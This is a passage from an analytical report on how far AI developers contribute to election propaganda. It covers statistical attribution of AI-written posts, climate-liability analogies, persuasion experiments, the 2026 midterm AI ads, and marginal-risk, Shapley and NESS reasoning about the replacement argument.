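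Claude's share = (share labelled Claude − 0.89) / 0.09

If each model wrote half the posts, the classifier labels 93.5% of them as Claude's, and the formula correctly gives Claude's share as 50%. But an error of one percentage point in the 93.5% figure shifts the result by 11 points. Chance alone produces a 95% range of about 33% to 67% with a sample of 1,000 posts, which narrows to between 48% and 52% with 100,000.

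A larger sample doesn't fix an error in the profiles. If the classifier labels 91% of Kimi K3's real posts as Claude's, instead of the 89% it labelled in tests, the same 93.5% means that Claude wrote only 36% of the posts, not the 50% that the researcher would report with great confidence.

### How climate researchers assign damage to companies

Climate researchers already assign damage to single companies without tracing the pollution itself back to its source. For *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), Richard Heede collected historical production records for 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. He subtracted the fuel that goes into products such as plastics, multiplied the rest by the emissions from burning each unit, and added emissions from production itself. The 90 producers accounted for 63% of the world's industrial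 emissions of carbon dioxide and methane between 1751 and 2010.

Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, went on to estimate the damage caused by individual companies' emissions. They ran a simple climate model with and without one company's emissions to find the company's effect on global temperature. They translated this into changes in extreme heat in each region and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the cost. By their estimate, emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020.

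The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, but even the lower one is far from zero. To prove that it contributes little, a developer would need the upper figure to be small.

The main objection to these calculations is that they hold an oil company responsible for what drivers and airlines do, since most of the emissions come from customers who burn the fuel. William Alsup, a US federal judge, raised this point in 2018 when he dismissed a suit by Oakland and San Francisco against five oil companies. He also noted that everyone had benefited from the fuel, and the calculations of damage leave those benefits out. An appeals court later set his ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds. The calculations also assume that no other company would have sold the fuel instead.

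All three objections would apply to AI developers. Operators who misuse a chatbot choose to do so, most users benefit from it, and the operators might have done the same work with a rival's model.

The physical part of the climate calculation is sound because fuel sales are on record and a barrel of oil produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. The gas also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it doesn't matter where it came from. A developer has something like Heede's production records, because it counts the text it sells. But a million words from a chatbot may all be school essays, or they may include a false closing time for a polling station, so the developer can't multiply its output by a fixed amount of harm per word.

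### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Chemical mass balance works because masses add up. Two sources can't both have emitted the same gram of soot. But in the port city, one company's model wrote the dockworker's post and another's translated it. If each company gets full credit, the shares add up to more than 100%. If they split the credit, somebody has to decide how much the translation deserves, which no measurement can settle. Text is also easy to copy, so the number of copies depends more on who shares a post than on which model wrote it.

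Watson's protocol also compares the sum of all the contributions with the weight of the particles on the filter, and the two should agree to within 20%. If the sum is much too low, a source is probably missing. But the shares in Geng and colleagues' calculation always add up to 100%, so if they left out a model, its text would be attributed to other models or human writers, and a poor fit would be the only sign of the omission.

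Polluters rarely change the composition of their emissions, even when they cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and lower their emissions during it, but on the road the cars still produced diesel exhaust. An influence operator, by contrast, can change the profile of a text with one instruction, such as telling a model to write like a retired dockworker who left school at fifteen.

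Fine particles are also directly harmful. The Joint Research Centre cites an estimate that they cause about 310,000 premature deaths a year in the EU, so a city that can trace its particles to their sources can also trace much of the harm. AI-written text, by contrast, is usually harmless. Visokay and colleagues found that nearly four-fifths of its growth came from the least connected websites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Some AI-written political text is also legitimate, such as a candidate's translated leaflet. A developer whose model wrote 10% of the political posts in an election could therefore be responsible for almost none of the manipulation or for most of it.

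Some harms can't be divided proportionally. Suppose two operators, using different companies' models, each reduce a candidate's vote by 600, and the candidate loses by 1,000. The lost votes add up to 1,200, half from each operator. But with only one operator involved, the candidate would still have lost by 400, so it makes little sense to say that each caused half of the defeat.

### What a monitoring network would need

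A monitoring station can sample the air that everyone nearby breathes, but social media feeds differ from person to person, so a network for political content would need a random panel of voters who agree to share the public posts they see. A web archive isn't a good substitute. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and the dockworker's post has only about 300. The network would also miss private messaging groups unless a member agreed to share the messages, which would seriously intrude on the others in the group.

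The network should count views rather than posts, for the same reason that Meta does. Visokay and colleagues measured exposure to websites by how often someone following links at random would land on them. The best-connected sites had 4% of pages but 30% of exposure, and AI text was less than half as common on them as on the least connected sites. A count of pages would therefore exaggerate how much AI text people read.

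The samples would have to be large. Suppose one developer's model wrote 0.2% of the political posts that voters see. To estimate this share to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, the network would need about 31,000 randomly chosen views if its test were perfect. With a test that catches 80% of the developer's posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would need about 280,000 views, even if it knew both error rates exactly. It would need more if the same popular posts kept turning up.

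The network would also need current profiles, so it would have to generate posts with each new model in every language of interest, edit them as operators do, and measure how the word patterns changed. It could do this for open-weight models too, without their developers' help. It would then have to test its method on mixtures whose proportions only outsiders knew, as researchers did for chemical mass balance.

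Developers could estimate from random samples how much political text their models write each month in each language, which would be the equivalent of an emissions inventory. Comparing these estimates with the panel's results could reveal mistakes in both, just as the EPA uses receptor models to confirm or correct its inventories. If a developer reported writing very little political text in Spanish but the panel found a lot that matched its profile, either the report or the profile would be wrong. Open-weight developers couldn't provide such an inventory.

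Investigators would still have to separate propaganda from ordinary political speech, since the word pattern doesn't distinguish them. They could check which accounts published the posts and whether those accounts worked together, then estimate the AI-written share of the propaganda alone.

When two developers' profiles are too similar to tell apart, the network should report a combined figure, as pollution scientists do for diesel and petrol exhaust. A regulator could act on that figure without dividing it, as economists have proposed doing with taxes on total pollution. A combined figure could also help a developer, because the total for all AI models is an upper limit for each of them. If AI wrote at most 3% of the propaganda that voters saw, no developer's model wrote more than 3%, however closely it resembled its rivals. If the 3% were an uncorrected count from a detector that caught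 only half of short, edited AI posts, the limit would be 6%.

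## How much does AI-made content change what voters believe or do?

Even if a developer knew exactly how much propaganda its model had written, it would still need to know how that propaganda affected readers. Researchers can study this without developers' logs by showing people AI-made content and measuring what changes. The results depend a lot on which change they measure.

Attitudes are the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and ask again after they have read a message or talked to a chatbot. The average can shift by 3 points without anyone changing sides, for example if everyone moves from 20 to 23, so a 3-point shift doesn't mean that 3% of people changed their vote.

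Ballots are secret, so researchers mostly have to rely on how people say they voted or plan to vote. Turnout is easier to check, so the effect that the operator in the port city wanted could in principle appear in official records.

Trust in elections can fall even if no one changes their mind about a candidate. This loss of trust is the hardest of the three effects to connect to any particular post.

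### Conversations with chatbots

The 12-point shift cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Paid participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The version published in *Science* reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people.

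The average shift was 9.4 points, and the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, reached almost 12. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and extra training would shift opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who were initially opposed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Most operations in the developers' case reports published posts and articles, so the results for written messages are more relevant to them than the results for conversations. The conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message shifted them by about 7 points. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found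 no clear gain from tailoring, but unlike the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it found none from interaction either.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was more than 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because people had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

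Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with debating champions and professional canvassers. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

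The same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). It is hard to dismiss an effect that lasts that long as participants saying what researchers want to hear. But a campaign that talked to voters in January would have lost most of the benefit by November.

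### From opinions to actions

AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A developer therefore can't use its model's effect on opinions to estimate how many votes the model might change.

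Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Giving away part of a £1 bonus, or signing a petition while already online, also takes less effort than going to a polling station.

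*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with what campaigns already do. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college funding and other benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

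That seems to conflict with the results against debaters and canvassers, possibly because the chatbots had different instructions. Chen and colleagues told theirs to build rapport, listen and show compassion, as canvassers do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a similar canvassing style was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, and that packing in information worked best. Chen and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how persuasive even the models of early 2025 could be.

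| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, UK policy issues | 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | 2–3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, US immigration policy | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% after five weeks |
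| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, UK policy issues | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% after five to ten months |

### Why paid participants differ from voters

These experiments don't test the hardest part of a campaign, getting people's attention. Researchers pay participants to read the message, and no rival campaign competes for their attention. The woman in the port city was unpaid and only glanced at a 50-word post on the bus. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

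Chen and colleagues tried to account for this by including the cost of reaching voters. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. But campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily, because they can buy more advertising slots, whereas they can't make millions of people chat with a bot about immigration.

But some campaigns now use chatbots to talk with voters. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Voters can also question chatbots on their own, but few did so about the 2026 midterms. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about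 the election.

Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects smaller than those of a real influence operation. Most participants had one conversation about an issue, while an influence operation can post every day for months. According to Nature Asia, participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers had also told the AI to stick to facts. A covert operator doesn't warn people or limit the AI to facts. But Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, so the lack of disguise may matter less than it seems.

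The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers, not personas that a voter had known for a year. Messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and the political influence company that Anthropic caught in 2025 was trying to build lasting relationships between its fake personas and real users.

The experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary propaganda post by a wide margin, since most people scroll past it. They are much less informative about operations that pick a few people and talk to them repeatedly.

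### Russian propaganda in the field

Field studies look at people who came across propaganda in ordinary life. The best-known one predates AI-written propaganda. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 US Twitter users with data on the posts that could have appeared in their feeds, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

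One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom were likely to vote for Trump anyway, and posts from news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. These are good reasons to think the Russian accounts changed few votes.

The most heavily exposed one percent of the study's 1,500 people is only 15, far too few to show whether heavy exposure changes anyone's vote. The researchers didn't decide who saw the posts, so the comparison could be misleading if exposed and unexposed users differed in other ways. The study also covered only one platform and the accounts that Twitter had identified.

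*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that started using AI to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

AI therefore seems to have helped this operation by increasing its output without making it less convincing. The study doesn't show how many voters the extra articles influenced. Doubling the number of articles could have doubled the number of readers, or just given the same readers more to choose from.

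### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 such ads by early September. Six weeks later the project's count was 220, with spending of at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

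Deck (2026) reported after the election, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, that this spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 election cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI.

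These totals measure what campaigns spent on showing the ads, which is a rough guide to how many people saw them. They don't measure what AI added, because Wesleyan's list includes ads that AI only enhanced, and a campaign might have spent the same money on an ad made by a film crew.

NPR concluded that the ads had failed to sway voters. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), Javaid reported that Republican strategists blamed inexperience, saying campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person), won the Texas Senate race.

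We can't tell from the election results how much the AI ads changed votes. Republicans ran most of the ads and did badly across the country, but without the ads they might have lost by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. Talarico won despite the deepfakes, but his victory doesn't show how many votes he lost because of them. If an ad swayed one voter in 200, its effect on the result couldn't be separated from those of the economy, the president's popularity and the candidates themselves.

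A campaign could measure how its AI-made ad affects votes compared with an ordinary ad by showing each in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes. Campaigns run such tests but rarely publish the results. Future ads may be better targeted than those of 2026. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reports that data AI companies collected during the 2026 election cycle will help direct future ads to very specific audiences.

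Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Someone given the wrong closing time for the polls could miss their chance to vote, but the developer can at least look for such errors in its own logs.

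### What a study that finds nothing can prove

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. In a small study, the data often won't contradict it even if the effect is real. "No significant effect" can therefore mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. Researchers choose a bound in advance, assume that the effect is at least that large, and ask whether the data rule this out. They have to choose the bound first because otherwise they could pick one just above whatever the study happened to find. The full test checks for large effects in both directions, but a developer that only wants to limit harm can check one:

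upper limit = observed difference + 1.645 × standard error

If the upper limit is below the bound, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the effect is too.

In an invented electorate of 5 million, an influence operation reaches 5% of voters, or 250,000 people. The developer wants to show that the operation took fewer than 2,500 votes from a candidate, which is one for every 100 people exposed. Researchers compare 1,000 exposed voters with 1,000 similar voters who saw nothing, and exactly half of each group vote for the candidate. The observed difference is zero, but the standard error is √(0.5/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the upper limit on the effect is 3.7 points. The study therefore can't rule out a loss of 9,200 votes.

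| People in each group | Upper limit if the observed difference is zero | Votes the study can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 percentage points | 9,200 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points | 2,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 percentage points | 920 |

Even if the operation had no effect, a study's estimate would rarely be exactly zero, so the study would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2,500 votes. To have the same chance of ruling out a loss of 250 votes, it would need about 3.1 million people in each group, but the operation reached only 250,000.

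Researchers can study fewer people if they ask them beforehand how they plan to vote. If the answers explained 80% of the variation in votes, a fifth as many people would be enough. The 2,500-vote bound would then be realistic, with about 6,200 people in each group, but the 250-vote bound would still require 620,000 per group. Studies run with a platform's help, such as Meta's during the 2020 US election, can be much larger than ordinary surveys.

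In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a difference of 0.0 points between the practised debaters and the AI when it was slowed to human speed, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This result would have passed an equivalence test with a bound of 2 points set in advance, but failed one with a bound of 1 point. Months later, they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, but the interval ran from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the effect could still have been as large as the 1.9 points they estimated for the AI.

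Real election margins vary widely. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. An operation that changed 2,500 votes would have moved that margin by at most 5,000, even if every affected voter had switched sides, so it wouldn't have reversed the result. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and the 2022 race for Arizona attorney general was decided by 280. Nobody knows in advance which elections will be that close, so a bound that covers nearly all of them has to be very low.

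A developer could get a tighter upper limit on its own effect by combining this evidence with an estimate of its share. Suppose a study shows that the whole operation caused the loss of fewer than 2,500 votes, and that the developer's model wrote at most 3% of the posts that voters saw. If all the posts were equally effective, the model would account for fewer than 75 of those votes. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. But equal effectiveness is a strong assumption, because the 3% could include the false closing time.

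### Has the alarm outrun the evidence?

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI and persuasion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. They think AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and by letting states that control AI build their preferred narratives into it.

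The evidence so far fits this view fairly well. Even ordinary political advertising, which reaches far more people than most influence operations, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. The website that Wack and colleagues studied produced more content but did not become more persuasive. Effects in experiments are large mainly when people spend several minutes in a conversation, and they shrink within months. Very little evidence supports the claim that AI propaganda is already swinging national elections.

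But the same studies would miss some kinds of harm. Suppose an operation targets 2,000 voters in one city. A national survey of 10,000 people in an electorate of 5 million would include about four of them. Even if the operation persuaded half of the 2,000 to stay home, the survey wouldn't detect the 1,000 lost votes.

Slow effects are also hard to study. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Its experiments simulated services such as Twitter and the voice assistant Alexa, but real exposure builds up over years from many sources, and hardly anyone in a rich country is unexposed and could be used for comparison. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a research agenda to find out whether, and how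 much, the mass of AI-made content online matters.

### Trust and the dismissal of real recordings

The same problem is worse for trust, because AI can reduce trust even among people who never see a fake. A voter may read a news report about deepfakes and start to doubt genuine videos. An experiment that compares people who saw a deepfake with people who didn't would not measure this effect, since both groups read the news. Publicity about an operation may also reach far more people than its posts did, even when the operation failed.

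In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main concerns about AI-generated election content were its accuracy and the damage it might do to public trust. Officials know their voters well, but these data don't measure whether the public has lost trust.

One part of the problem is the liar's dividend, the support that politicians win back by dismissing true stories as misinformation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, told more than 15,000 Americans about real scandals and then showed them invented responses from the politicians involved. Claiming that the story was misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen a video. The claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

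This result was reassuring about video at the time, but the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. After months of watching AI-made campaign ads, people may now more readily believe that a video is fake. Repeating the experiments today would show whether people still trust video evidence.

A developer would find it very hard to show that it contributes little to this kind of harm. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made without using any AI model, so there is no prompt to find, watermark to test or AI-made post to count. The excuse is believable because people know that AI can produce such recordings, and every developer of a realistic video or voice model has added to that knowledge.

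## If another model would have served as well, has the developer contributed?

Suppose a developer's model did write the dockworker's post, and the post did keep people at home. The developer could still reply that the operator would otherwise have used a rival's chatbot, so the same people would have stayed at home anyway. This is the replacement argument. It runs as follows:

- The operator could have switched to another model.
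- The operator would have done so, and the other model would have worked just as well.
- The harm would therefore have been the same without this developer, so its marginal contribution is zero.
- A developer whose marginal contribution is zero has contributed nothing.

Evidence about operators could support or refute the claims about switching. If those claims are true, the developer's marginal contribution is zero by definition. But the final step, from zero marginal contribution to no contribution, depends on what "contributed" means, and it can be wrong even if the developer is right about everything else.

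### Marginal risk

Marginal risk applies the same idea to harm that hasn't happened yet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. To assess it, an analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions.

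Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The study of disinformation, for example, neither described existing defences nor gave evidence of added risk. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images. People could already make these with Photoshop, but they could adapt an open-weight model to depict a particular person, and even novices could then use the adapted model.

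Such findings can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose that without any AI model, the operator in the port city could have paid people to write 400 posts instead of 2,000. In the earlier example, 2,000 posts led to 1,000 lost votes, so 400 would have led to 200. The chatbot so added 800 lost votes compared with a world without language models, which is the baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). It added none compared with a world in which a rival's equally good chatbot is available.

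*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. But it warns that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a baseline of existing models could let the total risk grow exponentially. If each release raises the existing risk by 3%, 24 releases double it, and every developer can truthfully say it added only 3%. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic and note that developers use inconsistent baselines.

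*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still defends the comparison, because a model adds little risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It concedes that most evaluations don't make the comparison systematically. It also notes that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, since users may train the model further and weaken its protections.

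A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. But a regulator who wants to limit total harm needs a baseline that doesn't rise with each release.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model gives novices dangerous help with known biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so newer chatbots don't change the baseline. But another clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

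Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The duty to stay stricter than the rival limits OpenAI, but if the rival keeps loosening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep loosening its own while remaining slightly stricter. The requirement about overall risk doesn't necessarily prevent this, because each change may add little to the risk the rival has already created.

The clause covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not election manipulation. OpenAI left persuasion out because it didn't fit the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists election interference but sets no risk levels for it. The clause may also change, since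 OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. The paper lowered the company's score for this.

Anthropic once committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of other companies from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. The company commits to keeping in line with the stricter measures only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

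GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than leaving in place promises that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy also requires regular risk reports, which thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says should describe a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small. Without absolute figures, every company could report a small marginal risk and readers would not know how large the total risk was.

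### Three developers and ninety votes

Suppose an operator writes three notices giving a false closing time for the polls, each with a different developer's model, and posts them in a neighbourhood group in the port city. Ninety people read all three, arrive too late and cannot vote. Any one of the notices would have misled all ninety.

Without developer A's notice, the same 90 people would still have lost their votes, and the same is true of B's and C's. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore zero, but if none of the three notices had existed, nobody would have lost a vote. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a marginal contribution of zero meant that a developer had contributed nothing, then none of the three developers would have contributed to the loss of the 90 votes, even though their notices caused it.

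The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this result. It treats the parties as if they joined one at a time, records how much harm each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
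| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The shares always add up to the total, even if the models aren't equally good. Suppose A's notice would mislead all 90 people, B's only 60 of them, and C's only 30 of those 60. The marginal contributions are then 30, 0 and 0, which leaves 60 lost votes unattributed. The Shapley values are 55, 25 and 10, which add up to 90.

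*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging in a model of three competing AI labs. The labs race partly for the prize of being ahead and partly because each considers only its own share of the danger they all create. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and coordination, but removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. The average is 65%. In this model, a common rule also reduces risk much more than one lab's restraint. The notices are an extreme case of this, because one developer that blocks such requests alone saves no votes, while all three together save 90.

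The Shapley value depends heavily on who counts as a party. If a fourth model writes a fourth notice, each developer's share drops to 22.5, although A has done nothing differently. If the operator is instead added to the three original developers, and no notice can appear without the operator, the operator's share is 67.5 and each developer's is 7.5. A developer could make its share look small just by adding parties to the calculation.

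### Models the operator didn't use

The replacement argument is usually about a different case, in which the operator used only A's model but could have turned to B or C. The Shapley value then depends on which models the calculation includes, and mathematics can't settle that choice. Including every available model still gives each developer 30, even though B's and C's models wrote nothing, while including only A's model gives A 90.

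The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, used by lawyers and philosophers, treats the two cases differently. It counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the textbook example, two fires reach a house at the same time, each large enough to destroy it. Neither fire was necessary, because the other would have burned the house down. But the test counts each as a cause, because each was a necessary part of a set, such as that fire, the wind and the dry timber, that was enough to destroy the house.

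When all three notices appeared, A's notice and the readers' trust in the group were together enough to make 90 people lose their votes, and trust alone would not have been. A's notice is therefore a cause, and so are B's and C's. If only A's model wrote a notice, only A's is a cause, because the test ignores what could have happened but didn't. In the same way, a gunman who kills someone is a cause of the death even if a second gunman was waiting nearby.

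I find no way for the replacement argument's last step to survive this test.

By that standard, A contributed even if B would have stepped in. But the test shows only whether A contributed, not how much. It also doesn't show fault, since the readers' trust counts as a cause too. Courts that need an amount have to get it some other way, for instance from market shares.

### If one of the models is open-weight

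Suppose C's model is open-weight. Its developer can stop offering it, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies that people already have. If the operator has a copy, 90 people would still lose their votes even if A and B both shut down.

A regulator deciding what A and B should do now can treat C's model as part of the background. A and B then add no harm, whichever is counted first, so their Shapley values are zero. A regulator dividing responsibility for the three original decisions to release a model would still assign 30 to each developer.

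Every other developer can therefore point to an open-weight model as an excuse, but only for the harm that model would have caused anyway. If C's notice would mislead only 60 of the 90 people, A and B together still add 30 lost votes, or 15 each.

C's developer could also have used the replacement argument on release day, when A's and B's models were already available and C's added nothing. Suppose that a year later, A and B introduce safeguards that would otherwise have stopped the operator completely. The operator turns to C's model instead, so the release of C's model now makes a difference of 90 votes. The developer of a closed model could respond by adding safeguards, but C's developer can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded.

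### Deleting a source or labelling it

Air-quality scientists face the same choice between two ways of counting a source's contribution. They can run a computer model with and without the source and compare the results, a method called source deletion. Or they can label each source's emissions in the model and track them to where people breathe them in.

The two methods agree when pollutants simply add up, but not when they react with each other. Ammonium nitrate, for example, can form when ammonia from farms reacts with nitric acid from traffic fumes. Suppose the air contains 8 micrograms of it per cubic metre. Deleting the farms removes all 8, and so does deleting the traffic, so the two effects add up to 16. Labelling assigns the ammonium, about 1.8 micrograms, to the farms and the nitrate, about 6.2, to the traffic.

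If two identical farms each emit enough ammonia to react with all the nitric acid, removing one doesn't change how much ammonium forms. Labelling the ammonia by source still assigns half of the ammonium to each farm.

Deletion shows what would happen if a source shut down, which a city needs to know before banning it. Labelling shows where the existing pollution came from, as chemical mass balance also tries to do, but not whether removing a source would help.

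A developer is using labelling when it reports that its model wrote 0.2% of the propaganda, and deletion when it argues that there would have been just as much propaganda without its model. Neither claim supports the other. If A's model wrote every notice and B's would have replaced it perfectly, A's share is 100% by labelling and zero by deletion. A developer that published only the lower figure would mislead readers.

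### How easily do operators switch?

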